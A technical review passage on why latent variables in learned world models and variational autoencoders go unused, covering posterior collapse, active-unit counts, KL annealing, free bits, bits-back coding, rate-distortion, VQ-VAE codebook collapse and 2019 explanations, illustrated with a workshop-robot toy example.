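# Latent variables that learned world models ignore, and how to keep them informative

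## What latent variables do in a world model, and how they can go unused

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually given the actions of an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), an agent can use these predictions to compare plans, to improve its policy (its rule for choosing actions), or to do some or all of its training away from the real environment. As Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, and its meaning has become rather loose.

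Many world models compress each observation into a much shorter list of internal variables, called latent variables or latents, and use these to make predictions. They do this because even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, most of which have no bearing on what the agent should do next. But some latents may end up holding no information, the rest of the model may not respond to the information they do hold, and the compression may discard facts the agent needs.

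### Encoder, predictor and decoder

*Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) lists three usual components of a world model. The encoder maps observations to latents; in one system that plays video games, it turns each frame into 32 numbers. The predictor, or dynamics model, takes the current latents and an action and outputs the next latents. The decoder maps latents back to something observable, such as an image. Some world models have no decoder and learn only by predicting latents.

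The encoder computes a latent z_t from what the agent has observed and done up to time t. The predictor gives a distribution p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t) over the next latent, where a_t is the action. Feeding the predictor its own output produces a rollout, a chain of predictions that can run many steps ahead without new observations.

Zhu warns against confusing the latent z_t with the true state of the environment, s_t. The encoder builds z_t from a partial view of the environment, and the two need not correspond one to one. For instance, an encoder that works on a single frame cannot encode which way a ball is moving, while one with a memory of earlier frames can.

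### Prior, posterior and the evidence lower bound

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) defines latent variables as variables that are part of a model but are not observed. For an observation x and a latent z, the prior, p(z), is the distribution of the latent before the model has taken any account of x. It is often a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior, p(z|x), is the distribution of the latent once x is known. In many world models, the predictor produces the prior for the next latent as a forecast before the next frame arrives.

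Computing the exact posterior is usually infeasible because it requires an integral over every latent value that might have produced x. The encoder therefore learns an approximation, q(z|x), typically a Gaussian whose mean μ and standard deviation σ the network computes from x. Researchers often call q "the posterior".

The standard measure here of how much two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of q from p is the average, over values drawn from q, of ln q(z) − ln p(z). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because it uses natural logarithms, its unit of information is the nat. A fair coin toss carries one bit of information, which equals ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

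Training a variational model means maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

ln p(x) ≥ E_q[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The left side is the log-probability that the model assigns to the observation. The first term on the right, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder can recover x from latents drawn from q. The second, the KL term, penalizes the encoder for any departure from the prior. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of q from the true posterior, so raising the bound tends to improve both the encoder and the decoder.

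For a Gaussian q and a standard normal prior the charge has a closed form, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, derive. Each latent costs

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

nats, and the costs of separate latents add up. Take a latent whose encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1. The sum in the bracket is 0 + 1 − 1 − 0, so the cost is 0 nats: the posterior is the prior, and the observation has moved nothing. Now take μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5. The bracket becomes 2.25 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386 = 2.886, and the cost is about 1.44 nats.

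It is tempting to read those 1.44 nats as the amount of information in the latent, but that is not quite right. The proper measure is mutual information, I(x; z), the average amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about x. *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse* (2022) gives the relation between the two:

average KL term = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of the latent pooled over the whole dataset. Neither part can be negative, so if the average KL term is zero, the latent carries no information. A positive average doesn't prove that the latent carries information, because it can come entirely from the second part. For example, if the encoder outputs μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5 for every image, the KL term is 1.44 nats per image, but the latent has the same distribution for every image and so carries no information about any of them.

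### Four ways to lose a warning light

Suppose a robot has to cross an aisle in a workshop. A warning light on the far wall is on at random half the time, and whenever it is on, a mechanical arm sweeps across the aisle a moment later. The robot trains in many workshops, half with green walls and half with white, and the wall colour is unrelated to the light. Before the robot looks, its uncertainty about the light (the entropy) is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A latent that copies the light perfectly carries that much information about it, which is the most any latent can carry.

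An **inactive** latent is constant, or has a constant distribution, whatever the camera records. Its mutual information with the image is zero, which *CR-VAE* (2023) treats as the sign of posterior collapse, the variational form of this failure. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) formally defines the condition as the approximate posterior, the true posterior and the prior all coinciding for every x. In models that only predict latents, the corresponding failure is representation collapse. In Zhu's example, the encoder maps every history to the same constant c, the predictor forecasts c with perfect accuracy, and the result is useless for any decision.

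The training score does not necessarily reveal an inactive latent. If the light were the only thing to reconstruct, a decoder that ignores the latent would assign probability ½ to each outcome and score ln ½ = −0.693, with no KL penalty. A decoder that reads a perfect copy of the light from the latent would score 0, but the copy would add a KL penalty of at least 0.693 nats, so using the latent would at best give the same total. If the light instead fills 20 pixels and the decoder has to guess each one separately, ignoring the latent gives a score of 20 × −0.693, or about −14 nats, while the KL penalty for a single copy can still be as low as 0.693 nats. If the decoder can infer the other 19 pixels from the first, the two options are level again. *Forget-me-not!* makes the general point that a decoder flexible enough to match the data without the latent leaves no incentive to incur the KL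 penalty.

In the **ignored** case, the latent copies the light, so a probe (a small model trained afterwards to read a known quantity from the frozen latents) would recover the light's state every time. But switching the latent by hand from "on" to "off" doesn't change the predictor's forecast for the arm, the decoder's picture, or the controller's action. One component can also ignore a latent that another uses. If the decoder draws the lamp correctly but the predictor never connects it with the arm, the reconstructions look fine and the forecasts are wrong.

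We can therefore learn little about a model's forecasts from finding a fact in its latents. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They left the true state intact in the latents and added noise to the transitions that the planner relied on. Their probes still recovered the state perfectly (R² = 1) while the reward fell. A noisy predictor is a related but different failure from an unresponsive one, and a probe misses both because it doesn't test the predictor.

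In the third case, the light is **omitted** from the latents. They vary, the KL term is positive, and downstream components respond, but the latents encode the colour of the walls. Because green and white are equally common, the latents again carry 0.693 nats of information about the image, as much as a perfect copy of the light would, but none about the light itself. No measure of total information can therefore distinguish this model from one that has kept the light. Zhu notes that a learned representation may keep features that are easy to predict and discard those that matter for planning. Wall colour is very easy to predict because it never changes during a run, so the predictor only has to copy it forward.

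**Unobserved.** Finally, the observations may lack part of the state, for example because the camera faces away from it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe two maps in sequence: the first takes the state to an observation, and the second, the encoder, takes observations to the latent. To preserve the full state, the combined map must be injective, meaning that no two states map to the same latent. If a workshop produces identical images with the light on and off, the first map has already merged the two states, and no encoder can separate them.

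This holds only if "never sees" is meant strictly. A red reflection on the floor, or a glimpse of the lamp two seconds earlier, puts information about the light into the history of observations, and an encoder with a memory could retain it. If the encoder doesn't retain it, the light is an omitted variable after all.

### What the planner loses

Zhu describes a typical way of planning with latents. The agent encodes an image of its goal, rolls the predictor forward under many candidate action sequences, and picks the sequence whose final latent is closest to the goal's. It carries out only the first action, observes again, and replans. This kind of planner has access to the world only through the latents and the predictor.

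Suppose crossing the aisle safely earns 1 point, being hit by the arm loses 10 points, and waiting earns nothing. A robot that responds to the light crosses when the light is off and waits when it is on, averaging 0.5 points. If the predictor has lost the information about the light but has learned that the arm sweeps half the time, the planner's best choice is never to cross, which earns 0. If the predictor instead always predicts a clear aisle, the planner always crosses and averages −4.5.

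All four failures produce those same scores, but each occurs in a different place. When a latent is inactive, the encoder passes no information through it. When a latent is ignored, the encoder passes the information on, but the predictor or controller does not use it. When a variable is omitted, the encoder has spent its capacity on something else. When a variable is unobserved, the camera did not capture it, so the information never reached the model. More training data from the same camera might conceivably help with the first three failures, but it cannot help with an unobserved variable.

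An agent can also behave well when its world model is inaccurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that two world models trained with reward, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could score well on simple control tasks even though their latent rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. One explanation they offer is that the networks that choose actions and estimate future reward compensate for the predictor's errors. In the workshop, a controller might learn directly to stop at the light, and the robot would cross safely even if its predictor did not represent the reason for stopping.

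### When an unused latent is no fault

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider want the latents to keep all of the state, because a model that preserves it can serve any task defined on that state. By that standard, dropping the wall colour is also a failure if the colour counts as part of the state. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) argues instead that a latent state is better when it keeps what its role requires and discards what interferes, and that more information does not by itself improve it. This is close to Zhu's notion of control sufficiency, which a latent has if an agent that acts on it can do as well as one that acts on the entire history.

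The second standard seems sensible for a robot that will only ever cross aisles, so its model can discard the wall colour. The first is more compelling when a model will later serve tasks that nobody has listed yet, since one of them may be to find the green workshop. Accurate prediction is not enough under either standard. Kim stresses that a latent can support good forecasts of future observations and still lack distinctions that affect reward. For example, a lamp that fills 20 of an image's 4,096 pixels contributes very little to the average error, even though whether the robot gets hit depends on it.

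Neither standard requires every latent to carry information. In the toy workshop, the light and the wall colour together amount to 2 ln 2, about 1.39 nats, and two binary latents could hold both. If the designer has provided 32, the other 30 could encode only duplicates and noise. In a variational model, they can match the prior, and each then adds 0 nats to the KL term. Kingma and Welling reported in 2013 that superfluous latents did not make their models overfit, which they attributed to the regularising effect of the variational bound. Spare capacity should therefore stay empty, and inactive latents are evidence of a fault only when the model is also missing a fact it needed.

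## Unused units in variational autoencoders, 2013 to 2017

When Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in 2013, they saw no harm in superfluous latents. By the end of 2015, other researchers had trained image VAEs in which more than half the latents did nothing, and text VAEs in which none of the latents did anything. Over the next two years, researchers introduced most of the standard terms for this problem and several remedies that people still use.

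### Counting active units

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, started from a simple idea: if a latent carries information about the image, its distribution should change from one image to the next. For each latent u they computed

A_u = Cov_x( E_{u∼q(u|x)}[u] )

and called the latent an active unit if A_u was above 0.01. For a single latent the covariance is just a variance. One takes the mean μ that the encoder outputs for each image and measures how much those means vary over the dataset. The threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1, when the prior has a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose mean is +0.5 for half the images and −0.5 for the rest has an activity of 0.25 and counts as active. If the means are only +0.05 and −0.05, the activity is 0.0025 and the latent doesn't count.

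Burda and colleagues trained their models on small black-and-white images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and of characters from many alphabets (Omniglot). A VAE with 50 latents had 19 active units on MNIST and 28 on Omniglot. A larger model with two layers of latents had 16 active units out of 100 in one layer and 5 out of 50 in the other on MNIST. The threshold for counting a unit as active mattered little, because the activity values fell into two widely separated clusters. Removing the inactive latents changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats, on scores of roughly 83 to 108 nats.

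Burda and colleagues also tested whether the inactive latents had got stuck early in training. Their importance-weighted autoencoder has the same architecture as a VAE but draws several latent samples per image and averages their weights before taking the logarithm. This gives a tighter bound and penalizes the encoder less when some of its samples explain the image badly. With 50 samples per image, the model had 25 active units on MNIST and 41 on Omniglot. They then swapped the objectives on MNIST. Further training with the importance-weighted objective increased the trained VAE's active units from 19 to 22. Further training with the VAE objective reduced the importance-weighted model's active units from 25 to 23 and worsened its negative log-likelihood from 84.78 to 86.02. Getting stuck early can't explain why latents that already worked became inactive, so Burda and colleagues attributed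 the problem mainly to the objective. The changes are small, though, and each comes from one model.

The other common measure is the average KL term of each latent, which can give a different result from activity. The uninformative latent from the previous section has a constant KL term of 1.44 nats but an activity of zero, which correctly indicates that it carries no information. Now suppose that μ is always 0, while σ is 0.5 when the workshop's warning light is on and 1 when it is off. The activity is again zero, but the KL term averages about 0.16 nats, and the latent carries a little information about the light. Neither measure shows whether the decoder uses the latent, so it was useful to remove the inactive units and check the score.

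*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) still uses the same formula and threshold to count active units, and reports that a standard VAE with 30 latents has 14 on MNIST and 17 on Omniglot.

### A decoder that can do without the latent

The image decoders in those experiments predicted each pixel independently given the latents, so any dependence between pixels had to pass through the latents. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) gave a VAE a much stronger decoder, a recurrent network that predicted each word from the words before it and a single latent vector for the whole sentence. They hoped the latent vector would hold features such as topic and style. In nearly every training run, the encoder instead output the prior for every sentence, so the KL term went to zero and the decoder worked as an ordinary language model.

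Bowman and colleagues gave two reasons why the decoder ignores the latent. First, a recurrent decoder can represent any distribution over sentences without the latent, so it can score close to the optimum even when the latent carries no information. Second, the latent is mostly noise early in training, and recurrent networks are sensitive to noise, so the decoder improves faster by relying on the previous words. Once the decoder ignores the latent, hardly any gradient reaches the encoder, and the latent stays unused.

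Their first remedy was KL annealing, also known as warm-up, which multiplies the KL term in the training loss by a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1. While the weight is 0, the encoder can store information without penalty, which gives the decoder a chance to learn to use it. The objective becomes the true lower bound once the weight reaches 1. In a typical run, the KL term rose sharply at first, fell sharply as the full penalty took effect, and then rose slowly as the model learned to encode information more efficiently. The speed of the weight's increase is another setting to tune.

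The second remedy, word dropout, weakens the decoder. During training it replaces a random fraction of the previous words with a generic "unknown" token, so the decoder has to get some of its information from the latent. In the extreme case, the decoder receives none of the previous words, only the number it has produced so far. Ordinary dropout on the decoder's input embeddings did not have the same effect.

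On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, a plain language model had a test negative log-likelihood of 100 (lower is better). The VAE with the standard decoder scored 101, of which 2 was the KL term. With neither remedy, training reliably ended with a KL term of zero and the same performance as the plain model. When the decoder saw no previous words, the negative log-likelihood without a latent rose to 135, and the VAE reduced it to 125, of which 15 was the KL term. Weakening the decoder therefore made the model use the latent, but the latent offset only 10 of the 35 points added by the weakening. The VAE figures are upper bounds, so the true values may be slightly lower.

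Likelihood may understate how useful the latent variable is. Bowman and colleagues also had a language model and a VAE fill in the last fifth of sentences from novels, and trained classifiers to tell the results from real sentences. A classifier using only which words occurred was right about 78% of the time for the language model and 72% for the VAE. The comparison somewhat favored the VAE, however, because both models generated text from right to left. The missing words therefore came first, and the language model had to pick the final word from its 15 most likely candidates without any of the sentence as context.

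*Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) described annealing and word dropout as common practice for text VAEs, but noted as a drawback how much tuning they took. Annealing also spread to speech synthesis, where *Discrete Acoustic Space for an Efficient Sampling in Neural Text-To-Speech* (2021) used it to prevent posterior collapse. Word dropout applies less widely because it only makes sense for a decoder that reads its own earlier output.

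### Free bits

Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, ran into the same trap with images. At the start of training the reconstruction term is weak, so the encoder drifts towards the prior, and there its gradients are too noisy to lead it out again. They wanted a remedy without a schedule. Their method, free bits, divides the latents into K groups and replaces the usual KL term with

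Σ_j max(λ, average KL of group j)

where j runs over the groups, the average is over the current batch of training examples, and λ is a floor in nats.

Suppose two groups of latent variables have average KL terms of 0.05 and 2.3 nats, and the floor is 0.5 nats. The ordinary KL penalty would be 2.35 nats. With free bits, the first group counts as 0.5 and the second as 2.3, for a total of 2.8. The total stays at 2.8 whether the encoder empties the first group completely or puts more information into it, raising its KL term to 0.5. The penalty increases once the group's KL term exceeds the floor, so at 0.6 nats the total is 2.9.

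The floor therefore allows a group to carry information but doesn't force it to. Below 0.5 nats the KL term contributes no gradient, so only the reconstruction term can train the encoder to use the group. Kingma and colleagues expected this to happen, since more information in the latents generally helps the decoder, and in practice they found every group at or above the floor. But if the decoder has already learned to ignore a group, the reconstruction term also gives the encoder little gradient, and the group can stay at 0.05 nats. A group that reaches the floor may still carry no information, since a posterior that is the same for every image can also have a KL term of 0.5 nats.

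Kingma and colleagues tried floors from 0.125 to 8 nats on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Floors between 0.125 and 2 nats improved the results, and a floor led a 24-layer network to use its layers of latents more fully. Free bits is still used, notably in the Dreamer family of world models.

### Why an empty latent can be the best solution

Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) argued in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* that when the decoder is strong enough, ignoring the latent is usually optimal under the VAE objective, so even perfect optimisation would leave it unused. All of the remedies above instead assume that the latent goes unused because training went wrong.

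They reasoned about the VAE as a way to send data over a channel. The sender first transmits a latent z, which costs −ln p(z) nats, and then the observation given that latent, which costs −ln p(x|z). The sender chose z at random from q(z|x). Once the receiver has x, they can run the same encoder and recover that random choice, so the sender can use it to carry part of another message and subtract that part from the bill. This scheme is called bits-back coding, and its average net cost is exactly the negative of the evidence lower bound. The cost obeys

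average code length ≥ H(data) + average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where H(data) is the entropy of the data, the least that any code can achieve. The second term is the penalty for an encoder whose approximate posterior differs from the true one.

Suppose the decoder models the data perfectly without z. Then x is independent of z, so the true posterior equals the prior, and the encoder can match it exactly by always outputting the prior. The penalty is zero and the code is optimal. If the model uses z instead, the true posterior is usually too complicated for the encoder to match, and the penalty is positive. In the earlier example, an empty latent and a perfect copy of the warning light tied at 0.693 nats. If using the latent adds a mismatch of 0.1 nats, the total rises to at least 0.793 nats, so the empty latent is better.

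This explains why annealing can fail even when it works as intended, because training ends with the same objective, which may still favour leaving the latent empty. The argument applies in full only to a decoder that can model everything, but Chen and colleagues drew a more general rule from it, that whatever the decoder can model locally stays in the decoder and only the remainder goes into the latent.

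They then used the rule to design a decoder that sees only a small window of neighbouring pixels, which is enough to predict texture but not the overall shape of an object. On MNIST, the latents of this model had an average KL term of 19.2 bits per image, against 37.3 bits with a decoder that predicted each pixel separately. Reconstructions kept the overall form of the digit but changed details such as stroke width. As in the text model, the weakened decoder did clearly better with latents than without them. On a version of MNIST, its test loss was 87.55 nats without latents and 79.48 with Gaussian latents, which had a KL term of 10.60.

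The design does not guarantee that the latents keep what a later user wants. On two datasets they lost useful information even though they were active and the decoder used them. On CIFAR-10 they often lost part of the colour, probably because neighbouring pixels predict colour very well. Chen and colleagues point out that colour can matter for recognising objects. When they let the decoder see neighbouring pixels only in greyscale, the latents kept more of the colour and the reconstructed objects were generally easier to recognise. On Omniglot, some reconstructions no longer showed the same character.

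Chen and colleagues still used earlier remedies, because their rule describes the optimum and training may not reach it. Their MNIST experiments used free bits, with an allowance of 0.01 nats per pixel, or about 7.8 nats for a 784-pixel image. For CIFAR-10, they replaced the hard floor with an adjustable weight on the KL term. The weight rises when the term is well above a target and falls when it is below. Lowering the weight reduces the penalty for storing information in the latent variables, but this helps only if the decoder can use that information.

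*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) argued that restricting the decoder wastes the strength of autoregressive models. It instead keeps the decoder at full strength and makes the latent also encode an auxiliary version of the image. The model has to encode this version whether or not the decoder reads the latent. The decoder then needs at best H(X|Z) further nats if it reads the latent, and H(X) if it ignores it. Since H(X|Z) is never larger than H(X), using the latent can in theory no longer hurt.

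### Equal scores, different latents

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, separated the lower bound into two quantities. The distortion D is the average reconstruction cost, and the rate R is the average KL term. The bound is −(D + R), and the information I in the latent lies between limits set by each:

H − D ≤ I ≤ R

where H is again the entropy of the data. With completely flexible encoders and decoders, every model on the line D + R = H gets the same, optimal score. At one end of the line is a model with R = 0 and D = H, whose decoder does all the work. At the other is one with R = H and D = 0, whose latent holds the entire input. The training objective has no preference between them.

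They demonstrated this on an artificial dataset. A hidden binary variable took one value 70% of the time, and noise blurred it so that each observation carried 0.5 nats about it. A VAE trained on the ordinary bound reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, with a rate of 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimise

D + |R* − R|

with a target rate R* of 0.5 nats. It fitted the data just as well, reached a rate of 0.4999 nats, and its latents formed two clusters that nearly matched the two hidden values. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

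A target is stricter than a floor. If the target is 0.5 nats, a model at 0.05 is penalized for the missing 0.45, so training pushes the rate up even if the decoder doesn't use the latent yet. Once the rate reaches the target, the loss can only fall further if the distortion does, and a decoder that already models the data as well as it can alone must use the latent to reduce it. The right target is hard to choose. Alemi and colleagues knew it because they had built the dataset, but it is unknown for data such as a video of a workshop. *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* (2018) adds that setting a target rate does not guarantee that training will reach it.

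A more familiar way to move along the trade-off is to multiply the KL term by a fixed weight β, as in the β-VAE. In Demisse's experiments on MNIST, halving the weight raised the number of active units from 14 to 18 of 30, and doubling it lowered the number to 11. But Alemi and colleagues note that a weight cannot select one model where many share the same slope, as they do along the whole line D + R = H.

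A likelihood score therefore gives little information about the latents. In a recent example from Demisse, two models with autoregressive decoders scored 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, a difference of less than 1%, but a measure of how strongly the decoder responded to the latents differed by a factor of 6.2.

### Discrete codes, and codes that nobody uses

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE, whose KL term is constant, so training cannot reduce it by making the latent variables less informative. The model replaces the encoder's output vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a table of K vectors, and passes that entry to the decoder. It represents an image or a video with a grid of such codes.

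The posterior puts probability 1 on the chosen code. *Hierarchical Quantized Representations for Script Generation* (2018) points out that with a uniform prior over the K codes, the KL term is therefore constant and can be dropped from the loss. The constant is ln K, about 6.24 nats for 512 codes, and the encoder cannot lower it by storing no information in the latent.

Choosing the nearest codebook entry is not differentiable, so training copies the decoder's gradient directly to the encoder. *The challenge of realistic music generation* (2018) describes a loss with three terms. The first measures reconstruction error, the second pulls the chosen entry towards the encoder's output, and the third pulls the encoder's output towards the entry.

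Even if the encoder chooses the same code for every image, so that the latent carries no information, the KL term is still ln 512, about 6.24 nats. Partial failure is common. *The challenge of realistic music generation* reports that when the data is varied, part of the codebook often falls out of use during training, which makes reconstructions worse. It calls this codebook collapse. A codebook entry that is never the nearest to an encoder output receives no gradient, so it stays fixed while the encoder's outputs move elsewhere. If only 40 of 512 codes remain in use, each choice of code can carry at most ln 40, about 3.69 nats.

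Unused codes are still a research topic because vector quantisation is still widely used. *VP-VAE* (2026) attributes them to the joint training of encoder and codebook, in which each must adapt to changes in the other, and it separates the two during representation learning. *NSVQ* (2026) instead tries to stabilise the encoder's drift.

### The same problem in sequences

World models process sequences, so a recurrent memory, as well as a strong decoder, can carry information that the latent would otherwise hold. Chung and colleagues introduced the variational recurrent neural network (VRNN) in 2015, which combines a recurrent memory with a separate latent for every time step. The memory determines the prior for the next latent, the encoder revises that prior using the new observation, and the decoder takes both the memory and the latent as input. The KL term at each step therefore measures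 how far the observation moved the latent from the prior.

In such a model, a KL term of zero is sometimes right, because the latent has nothing to add when nothing unexpected happens in a frame. It is a problem when something unexpected does happen and the latent still carries no information. Bowman and colleagues had cited the VRNN as a success in modelling speech and handwriting, but a year later Chen and colleagues listed it among the models whose autoregressive part ended up explaining all the structure in the data.

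In the workshop example, the light comes on in one frame and the arm sweeps across the aisle a moment later. The VRNN's recurrent state receives each frame directly as well as the latent, so it can record that the light came on even if the latent doesn't encode it. If the decoder can also model the frame without the latent, then by the coding argument the latent need not carry any information.

Z-forcing, a training method from 2017, trains the latent to predict what comes later in the sequence. A second recurrent network reads the sequence backwards, from the end to the current step, and summarizes what is still to come. An extra loss term trains the model to predict that summary from the latent. Since the light determines whether the arm will sweep, a latent that records the light predicts the summary better than an empty one. The backward network is used only during training, because the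 future frames it reads don't exist yet when the model is in use.

The extra term penalizes an empty latent, but it doesn't specify which facts about the future the latent should hold. The wall colour is also in every future frame. If the summary consists mostly of walls, a latent that records whether they are green or white can satisfy much of the new term and still omit the light.

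## Competing explanations of inactive latents, from 2019

By 2017 researchers held two broad views of why latents become inactive. Bowman and colleagues mainly blamed the early stages of training, while Chen and colleagues argued that an inactive latent can be optimal under the training objective. Three papers from 2019 offered more specific explanations: the encoder learns too slowly, the decoder assumes too much noise, or a deep network never learns to reconstruct its input well. Later papers added explanations based on identifiability and on the variances of the latents. Each explanation implies a different remedy and different reasons why annealing or free bits might fail.

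### An encoder that learns too slowly

Junxian He and colleagues, in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, start from another way of writing the evidence lower bound:

ln p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The encoder q appears only in the second term, so it is trained only to match the true posterior, p(z|x), which depends on the decoder. The decoder is trained both to raise the likelihood of the data and to keep the true posterior close to the encoder's output. At the start of training, neither the true posterior nor the encoder's output depends on the observation. When the decoder begins to use the latent, the true posterior starts to vary between observations, but an encoder that learns slowly still outputs nearly the prior. The decoder can then reduce the mismatch by ignoring the latent again. Once the true posterior and the encoder's output both equal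 the prior, training is stuck in a local optimum.

He and colleagues observed this in a small model with one latent, trained on artificial sequences. They tracked the means of the true posterior and the encoder's posterior for 500 sequences. The true posterior's means spread out first, while the encoder's stayed near zero. The true posterior's means then gradually returned to zero.

The remedy is to update the encoder alone until the bound stops improving, usually 30 to 100 times, before each decoder update. Ordinary training resumes when the mutual information between latent and observation stops rising, usually within five passes through the data. On two text collections, Yahoo and Yelp, ordinary training left all 32 latents inactive, while the extra encoder updates produced seven or eight active ones. The test negative log-likelihood on Yelp was 356.9, against 358.1 for a language model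 without latents. On Yahoo it was 328.2 against 328.0, so the latents carried information there without improving the fit. Adding annealing lowered the Yahoo figure to 326.7.

Raising the encoder's learning rate did not have the same effect as the extra updates. At two, four and six times the decoder's rate, the KL term stayed at zero, and at eight times or more it exploded. The extra updates, however, made training about two to four times slower. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the explanation but objects to the slowdown. It instead adds batch normalisation to the encoder, which rescales values within each training batch, and reports almost the same training speed as an ordinary VAE.

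### A decoder that assumes too much noise

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, reply that latents can collapse even when the encoder matches the true posterior exactly. They study a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. The decoder assumes that each pixel differs from its prediction by independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². (The encoder's standard deviation is written s here to avoid confusion with σ.) At its best, the model learns the principal components of the data, the directions in pixel space along which the images vary most.

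Let λ be the variance of the data along one of these directions, and suppose that a latent matches the prior when pooled over the dataset and carries r nats about an image's position along the direction. The best linear reconstruction then leaves an average squared error of λe^(−2r). Dividing this error by 2σ² gives the reconstruction cost, and adding the KL term gives the total:

cost = r + (λ / 2σ²) e^(−2r)

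The first small amount of information reduces the reconstruction cost by λ/σ² nats for each nat of KL. If λ is below σ², the saving is less than the price, so the best choice is r = 0. If λ is above σ², the cost is lowest at

r = ½ ln(λ/σ²)

For three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 0.2, this gives:

| Data variance λ | Information kept when σ² = 0.5 | Information kept when σ² = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
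| 4 | 1.04 nats | 0.49 nats |
| 1 | 0.35 nats | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

When λ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, using the latent adds 0.35 nats to the KL term and lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.5 nats, a net gain of 0.15. When λ = 0.2 and σ² is unchanged, even the first small amount of information lowers the reconstruction loss by only 0.4 nats per nat of KL, so the model leaves that direction out. Raising σ² to 1.5 removes the λ = 1 direction too, because the decoder treats variation of that size as noise.

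The encoder in this model can match the true posterior, so at the optimum the lower bound equals the likelihood. Lucas and colleagues also proved that the bound has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. In the linear case, therefore, the collapse results from the likelihood and its noise level, not from a slow encoder or the approximation in the bound.

Under this threshold, the features with the smallest variance λ disappear first. λ is summed over pixels, so it depends on how many pixels a feature changes and by how much. Suppose the workshop's warning light changes 20 pixels by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It is on half the time, so each pixel has a variance of 0.3²/4 = 0.0225, and λ is 20 times that, or 0.45. If the wall colour changes 2,000 pixels by the same amount, its λ is 45. A model with σ² = 0.5 keeps the wall colour and drops the light, although only the light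 predicts the arm. Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE implementations fix σ² at 1. At that setting, the light would have to change its 20 pixels by more than about 0.45 for the model to keep it.

Their remedy is to learn σ² along with the other parameters. In the linear model, the best σ² is the average variance of the directions that the latents leave out. With the three directions above and two latents, that is 0.2, and the latents carry 1.50 and 0.80 nats. The collapsed solutions then become saddle points, from which training can escape. But the two latents still encode the two directions with the largest variances, so learning σ² does not keep a low-variance feature from being left out when there are too few latents.

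Deep models only partly follow this theory. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST and counted a latent as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. With σ² fixed at 10, 90% of the latents collapsed. The share fell to 27% at σ² = 1, 3% at 0.1 and zero at 0.01. But the model with no collapsed latents was not the best. The lower bound (higher is better) was −1,022 at σ² = 1 and −3,697 at 0.1. A model that learned σ², starting from 1, reached −1,011 with 48% of its latents collapsed.

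The starting value also mattered when the model learned σ², which the linear theory does not predict. Starting from 10 instead of 0.01 raised the share of collapsed latents from 23% to 74%. With fixed noise on CelebA, a set of face photographs, the share rose from 3% at σ² = 1 to 75% at 0.3, then fell to 33% at 0.1, rather than falling steadily. The total KL term rose steadily as the noise decreased, so less noise let more information through overall without spreading it over more latents.

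### Deep networks that reconstruct badly

Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, identify at least five situations that people call "posterior collapse". First, superfluous latents may match the prior, which is harmless. Second, the designer may fix the decoder's noise too high. Third, a decoder that learns a flexible noise level for each latent value may put unlimited density on a single data point and describe the rest badly. Fourth, a powerful decoder may model the data without the latents. In these four situations, collapse is a property of the best solution under the chosen model. In the fifth, which most of the paper concerns, a better solution exists but training gets stuck at a bad local minimum.

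They first show that such minima can exist even in a nearly linear model. Their decoder multiplies the latent by its weights, then shrinks each result towards zero by a small amount α, stopping at zero. For any α above zero, some datasets have both a solution that reconstructs every example perfectly and a local minimum at which every latent matches the prior. The proof uses two data points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and one latent. Near the collapsed solution, a small increase in the weights leaves almost every output at zero, so the model gains too little to justify using the latent.

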